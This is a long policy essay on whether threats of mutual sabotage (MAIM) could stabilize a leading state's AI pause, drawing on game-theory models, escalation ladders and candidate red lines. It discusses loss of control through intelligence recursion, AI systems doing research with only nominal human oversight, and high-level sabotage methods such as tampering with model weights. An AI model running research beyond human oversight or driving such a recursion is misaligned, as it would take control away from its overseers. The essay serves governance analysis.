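# Whether threats of mutual sabotage would stabilize a state's AI safety pause

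## The pause problem and the proposal to deter by sabotage

An AI pause is a state's order to stop developing more capable AI, while safety research and the use of existing systems may continue. Its proponents usually argue that developers do not yet know how to keep very capable systems under human control and need time to learn. Pausing is hardest for the leader, the state with the most capable AI, because the state behind it, the rival, might carry on. The lead is the time, in months, that the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. One proposed remedy is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that endangers the others. The sabotage could range from covert tampering to missile strikes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) gave the idea its best-known form and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

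### Why each side fears the other

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and pauses for a year. A rival that keeps up its pace catches up halfway through and ends the year six months ahead. Real leads may be about that short. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), an essay answering critics of MAIM, cites two of those critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, as saying that the United States and China are probably only months apart. A state that falls behind in AI might not be able to catch up again, as firms in most industries can, because capable systems help to build their successors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

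This fear recurred in the American debate over slowing AI development in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development of AI models under close supervision, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. President Trump rejected the call the next day. He said that the United States was ahead, that he wanted to keep it there, and that whoever won in AI would win, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026). Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In December Amodei said that the United States should pause only if China did too. He called the chances of that "very low" but thought the attempt worth making, according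 to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

The Chinese experts Qi quoted saw both the calls to slow down and the refusals as part of the same policy of containing China. A leading state therefore cannot assume that its rival will see a pause as a gesture of restraint.

The rival has its own reasons to fear a leader that does not pause. The Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is the first author of the MAIM paper, described two possible outcomes in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. If a state builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it will either keep control and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and put every state in danger, including itself.

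On the first branch, the fear is that the state with superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an interview for the legal site Lawfare, Hendrycks said that AI might make the oceans transparent enough to expose nuclear submarines, or help to design a missile shield that could stop a retaliatory strike. Either advance would weaken the nuclear forces that now protect a weaker state from a stronger one. Promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia.

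The second branch depends on how a state would get there. According to the MAIM paper, the most likely route is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks said in the interview that a company with about 200 researchers might suddenly have 100,000 artificial ones, all world-class and working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. He added that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think people might lose control of such a process, which would give a state's allies as much cause for alarm as its enemies.

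A government that believes AI could bring dominance but discounts loss of control has strong reason to fear a rival's project and little reason to pause its own. Trump's position in September was close to this. He prized the American lead and, as 凤凰网 reported, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", whom he accused of hyping things that would never happen.

### The proposal and its ladder

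Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues against an American "Manhattan Project" that would widen the country's lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks thought this plan was out of date. He told Frazier and colleagues that the United States and China were too close for either to count on a large lead, and that nobody could hide such a project from satellites or explain why several hundred top researchers had suddenly disappeared. The paper instead proposes combining deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening a country's own AI industry and chip supply.

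The argument for MAIM is that both outcomes of a state's AI project threaten its rival's survival, so the rival will try to disable the project before learning which one it faces.

The authors claim that a state will also find sabotage fairly easy, because an AI project is simpler to sabotage than to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja list three weaknesses. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that a state cannot easily bury them. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing all this would take a long time and would slow the project that the defences were meant to protect. Hendrycks also gave the example of Slack, the office messaging program, in which a single unknown flaw would let a foreign intelligence service read most of what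 the leading American laboratories discuss.

If both steps hold, a state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to wreck the project before completion, and that expectation should make it less willing to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, a ranked series of hostile steps, each more severe than the last:

1. Espionage comes first. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable, and damage nothing.
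2. Covert sabotage follows. Insiders, some of them under blackmail, tamper with training data, with chip factories or with a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Hackers may quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. In overt cyberattacks, the attacker gives up concealment and goes for the systems that cool the chips or for nearby power plants.
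4. Kinetic attacks destroy datacenters physically, for example by drone or missile. The authors think these are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview, since an attacker can disable the power plant instead.
5. Broader hostilities are the last resort. Here the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay in a single-author series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons to escalate attacks in steps. A state under mild attack still has a chance to back down, and the attacker may not know whether milder methods work until it has tried them.

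*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this standoff is unlikely to stay stable without deliberate measures. States should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a computing project for the start of a general war. They should also build datacenters far from cities. Hendrycks compared this with Cold War "city avoidance", under which each side aimed its missiles at military bases rather than at cities. A power plant that supplies only a datacenter is far safer to attack than one that also supplies hospitals.

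The third, odder measure is that states should refrain from hardening their AI projects against attack. The reasoning comes from missile defence. A state that can withstand its enemy's attack no longer has to fear it, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union limited their anti-missile systems by treaty in 1972. Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to secrecy. He said that securing American laboratories against a foreign intelligence service would take many years, hurt their competitiveness and make the standoff less stable. He pointed instead to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly observation flights over each other's territory.

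The last of the main measures is transparency. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of datacenters. Both are forms of verification, the agreed means by which states check each other's compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage, rather than goodwill, to motivate governments to adopt such checks, because a state that opens its project to inspection gives its rivals less cause to attack on suspicion.

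### A forecast and a recommendation

The proposal contains a forecast and a recommendation, and either could be right without the other. The forecast is that rivals will threaten each other's AI projects by default, whether or not any government has heard of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues even write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The recommendation is that states should maintain the resulting standoff and stabilize it with the measures above. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that this amounts to advocating attacks, and their aim is a threat that nobody has to carry out.

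The evidence for the forecast is thin. In the Lawfare interview, published the same month as the paper, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later and did not claim that China was talking about such things. He expected officials to come round as AI grew more prominent. That is much weaker than "already". MIRI's essay ends by asking why, if the incentive is so strong, states have shown no threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Successful covert sabotage would leave little for outsiders to see, but a threat has to be heard to deter anyone.

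Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, doubt that governments have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on competitors' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and need little excuse to do so. Their answer is persuasive about preparation but less so about the decision to attack, which a head of government would have to make and which carries risks that routine intelligence work does not.

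The original paper describes MAIM as the default, but the later essay, from September 2025, calls the default "unstructured preemption" and presents MAIM as a more orderly arrangement that states should convert it into. The change matters because Hendrycks and Khoja answer several objections by saying that the dangers, such as an attack launched on poor intelligence, come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That defence works if states would attack each other's datacenters anyway, but if they would otherwise have left them alone, a doctrine under which they prepare attacks adds a danger of its own.

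### Moratoria and the use of force

Unlike a leader's pause, a moratorium requires several states to stop together, usually under a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss the voluntary version. Militaries want some of the capabilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, such as skill at hacking. Without verification, each side will suspect the other of working in secret and will keep working itself. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will renege on a treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force, and that some will then attempt an intelligence recursion.

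Others who take the danger seriously share the worry. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, assumes that any treaty on superintelligence will be vulnerable to defection because a defector might gain such a large advantage. The incentive is stronger when only one side has stopped, because a rival that attempts a breakout, a rush past the forbidden point, gains on a leader that is standing still.

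None of this rules out a moratorium backed by force. Hendrycks and Khoja write that wary states would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without "a robust mechanism to detect and deny violations", and they offer MAIM's tools as the beginnings of one. But the proposal was not designed for a general halt. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he did not expect companies to stop voluntarily. He expected competition to move into robotics, chips and drones, while states deterred each other from the one thing that would upset the balance. The proposal's leading example of a red line, the development or act that would trigger sabotage, is an intelligence recursion. Both sides could keep advancing for some time before either came near it.

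The idea of using force to uphold a halt is older than MAIM. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

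Many readers took this as a call for nuclear war, and Yudkowsky added clarifications over the next two days. He wanted to keep the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons. He said the allies should strike with conventional weapons, even if the target state had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply, and should announce this well in advance, because he believed unclear threats had started both world wars. He conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten to strike a country for breaking a treaty it never signed. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

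Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal and MAIM both end in attacks on datacenters, but they differ in ways that matter to a state considering a pause. Yudkowsky imagined a coalition that has already stopped and polices those outside it. MAIM has no coalition, and each power threatens the others while developing its own AI. Yudkowsky would also act much earlier, when a large cluster is being built, whereas MAIM would allow large clusters to run and forbid only certain uses of them. Yudkowsky's proposal is structurally, if not politically, closer to what a paused leader would need.

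### Denial, punishment and the nuclear comparison

Deterrence theorists distinguish two ways to discourage an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. MIRI's example is a state that arms an ally so that an invader would struggle to conquer it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the loss of the act's gains, so that even a successful aggressor ends up worse off. Economic sanctions after an invasion are an example.

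Most of MAIM's escalation ladder is denial. Tampering with a training run, cutting the power and bombing the datacenter differ greatly in violence, but all aim to make the project fail. The ladder reaches punishment only at broader hostilities, when the attacker threatens things unconnected with AI. Where that boundary falls matters because strategists often regard credible denial as steadier and less escalatory than punishment. But according to the same essay, denial may not deter a determined state unless it makes failure almost certain. If sabotage only delays a project, the threatening state has to move towards punishment to deter it.

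Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment. Under mutual assured destruction, the doctrine whose name MAIM echoes, each side keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to devastate the attacker afterwards. Retaliation would not undo the attack, so the threat works only if the other side foresees it and never strikes. Under MAIM, the threatening state instead attacks before the rival has used its AI against anyone, to keep the rival's project from succeeding. This is preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later, though Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

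Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM would not work as nuclear deterrence has, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and partly because a victim might not be able to tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. They say a state would disrupt a project when it saw an imminent threat, not after being attacked, and a government that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it can't tell who would carry it out. They add that nuclear deterrence has itself survived considerable strain on its textbook assumptions. Hendrycks had already told Frazier and colleagues that he chose the acronym largely as an allusion to mutual assured destruction.

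The reply is convincing against the demand for a secure retaliatory force but less so on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja write in the same essay that where states have failed to agree on what is unacceptable, early escalations also signal that someone has crossed a line. That signal works only if the target knows it was sabotaged and by whom. If engineers attribute a spoiled training run to a software fault, their government receives no warning, and if the government blames the wrong country, it will misjudge whose line it crossed.

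Dropping the nuclear standard also means that a state threatening sabotage must judge, from outside and before a rival's project is finished, whether the project has become intolerable. It may sabotage a tolerable project or fail to stop an intolerable one. Nuclear deterrence largely avoids this problem because a state can wait until warheads have landed before it retaliates.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to hold for most of a century. In the interview, Hendrycks left open the possibility of building superintelligence after that, if states pursued it together and shared the benefits.

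## What the threat must achieve for a state that pauses

A rival can give the leading state a reason to pause by threatening to sabotage its AI project. Once the leader has paused, it can deter the rival from overtaking it by threatening the rival's project in turn. The case for MAIM rests mainly on threats against whichever state is closest to dominance, but a state deciding whether it can safely pause needs to know how its own threat would affect a state behind it.

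### Pressing the leader and restraining the rival

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the case for pressure on the leader into three steps, with the United States as leader and China as rival. First, China must expect that an American monopoly on superintelligence would leave it almost powerless. Second, China must carry out an attack that delays American development by at least six months. Third, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the chances at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the steps before it, or about 25% for all three.

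That estimate concerns an American slowdown under Chinese pressure. It is evidence about China's restraint during an American pause only if the fear that would lead China to threaten sabotage would also lead it to stop its own AI development. Delaney thinks it might, because a government worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American ones, and attacking while racing ahead would invite escalation.

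That would hold for a government that feared loss of control, but not for one that feared only American domination. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford thinks that fear of domination would drive China, and that a leadership that expected superintelligence to bring world domination would be inclined to race while threatening the United States with sabotage. In that case, China's threat would fully deter the United States but do nothing to protect an American pause.

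Pausing also makes the threats less mutual. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas racing speeds both up. Once the leader has stopped, it has no frontier training run left to lose, and only the rival's project remains at stake. A leader with far better intelligence and cyber forces might still hold back a rival that could do little to it in return. But that leader would have paused because of its own worries about safety, without pressure from the rival.

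Two states can fear the same accident and still prefer different outcomes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theory model in which two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the rival races.

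The formulas in their appendix show how wide the gap can be. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states paused. The leader then prefers to pause, even against a racing rival, once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. The rival keeps racing against a paused leader until that harm exceeds about 3.6 times the value of a safe win. The leader is more willing to pause because it would probably win anyway, while a rival that also paused would probably lose. A longer lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the rival less willing.

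Roussel and colleagues do not include sabotage, so in the range between 1.4 and 3.6, a paused leader would need a threat or some other inducement to change the rival's mind. They also assume that both states consider losing control equally bad. A rival government that took the danger less seriously would need more persuading.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

The MIRI essay *Refining MAIM*, which draws on the political scientist Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, gives seven conditions that a deterrent threat must meet. For a paused leader they are:

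1. The rival cannot do what the leader wants to prevent without crossing the red line.
2. The leader can monitor the red line.
3. The leader can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the leader is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that the leader is willing to carry it out, despite the costs to the leader itself.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain. The essay calls this the threat's potency.
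7. The rival's government responds to costs and benefits. It need not be perfectly rational, but it must weigh consequences at all.

MIRI applied the list to MAIM and concluded that the biggest problem was the red lines, which it judged unclear and hard to monitor. It also doubted the threat's potency because it expected sabotage to delay a project without ending it.

A pause makes the requirements on the list harder to meet. One is that a rival must be unable to commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line. In MIRI's example of American efforts to deter an invasion of Taiwan, the invasion is both the unwanted act and the red line. In AI, the two can be very different. A paused leader wants to avoid being overtaken, and a rival could overtake it by ordinary development without starting an intelligence recursion. Forbidding recursion might therefore prevent a catastrophe, but it would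 not preserve the lead. Potency is also harder to achieve, because a rival gains more from a breakout while the leader is paused.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows how the conditions combine. Its numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear, and none is an estimate.

Let L be the lead, P the length of the pause and d the delay that sabotage imposes on the rival, all in months. If the rival otherwise keeps to the leader's old pace, the lead at the end of the pause is

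L − P + d.

In the earlier example, with a six-month lead and a twelve-month pause, the leader ends the pause d − 6 months ahead. Sabotage must delay the rival by more than six months for the leader to stay ahead, and by twelve months for the leader to keep its original lead.

To delay the rival at all, the leader must detect the breakout, decide to act and then succeed. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, each given the steps before it. The chance of stopping a breakout, x, is their product, 0.21. If successful sabotage sets the rival back nine months, the expected delay is 0.21 × 9, or about 1.9 months, and the leader resumes about four months behind on average instead of six. About one time in five it ends up three months ahead, and otherwise it ends up six months behind. With the threat, the leader can pause for just under eight months, instead of six, before it should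 expect to lose its lead.

Perfecting any one step would not be enough. Certain detection raises the expected delay to 2.7 months, certain success to about 3.2, and a certain decision to act to 3.8. An expected delay of six months requires x to be two thirds, which means a chance of about 87% at every step. Repeated attempts help more, since four independent chances at 0.21 each would give a 61% chance of at least one success. But an intelligence agency that misses a hidden datacenter once will probably miss it again, and a government that decides against sabotage once may do so again. Methods of sabotage may also run out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, raise the possibility that each side will strengthen its defences until no usable form is left.

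Deterrence promises more than sabotage does. A rival that joins the pause gives up all twelve months, and the leader keeps its six-month lead without attacking anyone. To see when that happens, consider the rival's choice. Let G be its gain from a successful breakout, C the added cost of being stopped, beyond the loss of that gain, and B the value to it of joining the pause. A breakout succeeds with probability 1 − x and fails with probability x, so its expected value is (1 − x)G − xC. The threat deters the rival if

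(1 − x)G − xC < B,

which rearranges to

C > [(1 − x)G − B] / x.

If joining the pause is worth nothing to the rival, B is zero, and at x = 0.21 the rival's loss from being stopped, C, must exceed about 3.8 times (0.79/0.21) its gain from breaking out. That gain may be close to world dominance, so no damage to a datacenter would be a large enough loss. The leader would have to resort to punishment, because denial alone is a weak deterrent here. With B and C both at zero, even a 99% chance of failure would not deter the rival, because a failed attempt leaves it no worse off than not trying, apart from the money spent.

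The result changes quickly as B grows. The table gives the smallest C that would deter the rival, as a multiple of G. The middle column is for a leader that is certain to act on what it detects, and the last column uses the two-thirds chance that would bring the expected delay up to six months.

| Value of joining the pause (B) | x = 0.21 | x = 0.42 | x = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
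| 0.25 G | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 G | 1.4 | 0.2 | none needed |
| 0.75 G | 0.2 | none needed | none needed |

At x = 0.21, adding one unit to B has the same effect as adding nearly five to C, because the rival receives B for certain if it joins but suffers C only about one time in five if it doesn't. B might include the rival's own relief from the danger of losing control, a share in the benefits of later AI, or a believable promise that the leader will not exploit its lead. B can also be negative, since a rival that suspects the leader of working in secret, or of planning to resume and pull further ahead, may see joining as a loss. If that loss is a fifth of G, the required C rises to 4.7 times G.

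In the model, the rival is risk-neutral. MIRI's essay notes that governments are often more cautious, and that a leadership might not try if failure would be likely and expensive, even when the expected value favours trying. But it adds that fear of a rival's victory could make a government more willing to take risks.

For the leader to pause, the threat must make holding back less dangerous than building. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. A Chinese superintelligence would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the government considers equally bad, so it builds. To reverse that decision, a sabotage threat would have to cut the 20% to below 10% by stopping more than half of the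 breakouts that would otherwise succeed. If it stopped only 21% of them (x = 0.21), the danger would fall to about 16%.

### Whether being sabotaged costs more than halting

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection to MAIM from the political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or another state sabotages it. If the two losses are "essentially the same", the threat gives no state a reason to halt.

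In the model, this means that the rival's position after being stopped, −C, equals its position after joining the pause, B. Putting B in place of −C turns the condition for deterrence into

(1 − x)G + xB < B,

which simplifies to G < B. The probability x has dropped out. Unless sabotage is certain to work, the leader's intelligence and cyber weapons make no difference, and the rival holds back only if it would have preferred the pause anyway.

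The illustrative numbers are worse for the leader than RAND assumes in its objection. The rival loses twelve months of progress if it joins the pause and nine if it is successfully sabotaged. Counting only time, it therefore does better to defy the leader and be sabotaged, which leaves it three months behind, than to comply, which leaves it six months behind.

But sabotage can take more than time from a state. A state that halts keeps its chips, goes on using its existing systems and collects any benefits that came with the pause, whereas a state whose datacenter burns down loses the hardware and, if it has broken an agreement, may lose the benefits too. The objection is therefore strong against covert tampering with a training run and weaker against physical destruction. Under the model's condition, being stopped must leave the rival worse off than halting by more than (1 − x)/x times the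 amount by which a successful breakout beats halting. At x = 0.21 the multiple is again about 3.8.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats against especially dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion, would steer it towards safer ones. A state that hardened its datacenters and refused inspection would reveal its intentions, which would help others justify sterner measures. They also doubt that any state would persist at all costs once it foresaw such a response.

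The slowing effect is the easiest to test. A rival working at half speed makes six months' progress during a twelve-month pause and draws level just as it ends. If sabotage adds its expected 1.9 months of delay, protecting the project has to slow the rival by only about a third for the same result. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If it halves the chance of success to 0.3, the expected delay falls to about 0.9 months, and protection must slow the rival by about 42%. MIRI's essay describes a similar effect in tabletop exercises its author watched, where players acting for the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly.

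Steering the rival away from recursion may be worth more than slowing its progress. The model assumes that the rival advances at a steady pace, but a recursion could pack years of progress into months. A threat that prevented this would spare the leader the worst outcome, though a rival using ordinary methods would still catch up after six months. The value of information about the rival depends on when it arrives. A leader that learns three months into the pause that its rival is hardening against sabotage and racing is still three months ahead and can resume work.

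Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can help without stopping the rival. They judge MAIM by whether the world is safer with it than without it. But a state deciding whether to give up a year of progress needs the threat to do more than slow the rival, because a slowed rival may still pull ahead.

### What published models assume and find

In the worked model, the threat has less to achieve if joining the pause is worth more to the rival than breaking out. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also make racing so dangerous, through war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home, that each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do so. This is a trust dilemma. It is stable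 if both states hold back and also if both race, because in either case neither state gains by changing course alone.

In Katzke and Futerman's table of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. As printed, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and a state that races alone gets 0, so holding back would be the better choice whatever the other state did. These two numbers must be swapped to produce the trust dilemma they describe. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-ninth likely to do the same. This low threshold is why they think that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support cooperation. But the threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is so large, and a government that gives little weight to the risk of losing control of AI would not accept a payoff of 10 for stopping.

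*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), does not specify the size of the reward. In its model, two identical countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost.

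Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then gains it 20% of the difference of 80, or 16. If the shared cost is below 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the shared cost is above 16, mutual restraint becomes stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

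The report does not include an option to sabotage. Adding one to this example, with the same 0.21 chance of stopping a country that accelerates alone, lowers the critical shared cost from 16 to about 5, provided that the stopped country is then certain to come second and causes no shared cost. The effect is large for such an unreliable threat because the other country is still working and takes first place when the accelerating country fails. A paused leader's threat is weaker because the leader is not working to take first place, so its rival loses much less if a breakout fails.

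Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. Each country can then punish the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently, and this can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. The countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns before AGI if the chance per round is 10%, but only one if it is 50%, so the threat of losing future cooperation then deters little. The punishment weakens as AGI approaches, which is also when a leader is most likely to want a pause.

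*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes a race is already under way and each side must choose when to deploy AGI. The side that deploys first takes most of the prize, but a failure to control the system ruins both equally. A state therefore faces the same expected disaster whether it deploys first or second, so making the disaster larger does nothing to deter deployment. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a larger disaster makes striking less attractive.

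The cancellation depends on somebody deploying in any case, so shared danger can still hold a rival back if the rival is convinced that the leader has truly stopped. Its own breakout would then create a danger that waiting would avoid. Proof that the leader is keeping to its own pause thus raises B. Sharing the prize also raises B, and is one of two remedies that Tan proposes, along with liability for unsafe deployment. In his formula, promising the loser a quarter of the prize doubles the value that AGI must reach before a state rushes to deploy it, and promising 40% multiplies that value by five.

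*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes accumulating shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated play can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but is destabilizing in Root's, so a leading state cannot assume that a long relationship with its rival will make the threat more stabilizing. Root's result also supports the forecast that states will sabotage each other more than the hope that they will only threaten to. If sabotage is worthwhile whatever the other side does, joining the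 pause does not make a rival safer, so the threat gives it no reason to join.

The "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in Barnett and Scher's agenda has no payoff table, but it accounts for time, which the formal models mostly leave out. The arrangement is stable only if states can detect and respond to a dangerous project faster than any state can complete a breakout, so stability depends on how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects and how long a breakout takes. Security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists and criminals while letting rival governments in. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether such a regime is likely or stable. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as medium, and rate both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt.

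A state with a six-month lead has only six months from its rival's first hidden step to notice, decide and act before the rival catches up. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could lengthen breakout times by dismantling datacenters and chip factories, and improve visibility by letting each other monitor what remains. They observe that these changes would make a regime of sabotage threats resemble a negotiated halt.

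## Choosing the red line

The earlier in a project a red line falls, the more warning it gives. A ban on building large datacenters would let the leader notice a breach long before the rival had anything dangerous, but it would also forbid a lot of harmless work. A ban on only the last step before superintelligence would forbid very little, but it would leave the leader very little time to respond to a breach. The debate over MAIM and pauses has produced four main candidates for the line.

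| Red line | What the rival may still do | Warning it leaves | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | All AI research that people still direct | Days to years, depending on the forecast | Keep a few people nominally in charge |
| Named capabilities, such as expert hacking | Build any model without the listed skills | Little, because developers discover many skills only after training | Add the skill after the test |
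| Size of training runs | Train smaller models and run existing ones | The length of the run, plus the time needed to exploit the result | Get more out of each run with better software |
| Chip stocks or new datacenters | Use the chips it already has | Months or years of construction | Hide the chips or spread them out |

### Waiting for a recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an intelligence recursion from today's research, in which AI assists people. A red line at recursion would therefore permit nearly everything laboratories now do, including training larger models and leaving most of the programming to AI, but it would forbid what some of them hope to do next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which is much the same as an intelligence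 recursion.

MIRI objects that the line comes too late, because a state would react only at the last possible moment, when a rival deploys systems capable of recursion. The step from permitted to intolerable use could also be very short, since systems allowed to program autonomously might write a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

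Even if they are right, a paused leader has less time to save its lead than to prevent superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a recursion that speeds up AI development tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a rival six months behind a paused leader would catch up in about 18 days, however far off superintelligence still is. The leader would have longer if the speedup built gradually.

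A rival might catch up with a paused leader without a recursion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. If a rival worked at twice the leader's old pace, with people still directing the research, it would erase a six-month lead in three months without crossing the recursion line.

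### Evasion by small steps

MIRI and Wildeford both warn of "salami slicing", in which a state approaches a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI considers the problem familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan. In AI, a rival can do this without planning to, because AI's usefulness to researchers grows smoothly as models improve. Wildeford's essay adds that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike.

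Suppose a state with a six-month lead pauses on 1 January and threatens to sabotage any project that does AI research without human researchers. In January the rival's AI systems write all the code, and people design the experiments. By March the systems design the experiments too, and people approve each one. By May people approve them in daily batches. By July a few managers sign a weekly summary that they have no time to check. The rival's laboratory never removes its last human researcher, so its government can truthfully say that it has not crossed the red line as written.

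If the rival's pace also rises by a tenth each month, it doubles in a little over seven months, and no month looks very different from the one before. The rival catches up with the leader in May, while people are still approving daily batches. A leader that tolerated daily batches will also struggle to explain why weekly summaries justify an attack.

Moving the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible would give more warning. According to MIRI, an appendix to the MAIM paper lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as "critical capabilities". MIRI objects that capabilities advance broadly, so a developer that only wants a better programming model will probably also get one that is better at AI research. A ban on the research skill would then amount to a ban on better programming models. MIRI also argues that developers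 can't predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, so a state could cross the line by accident.

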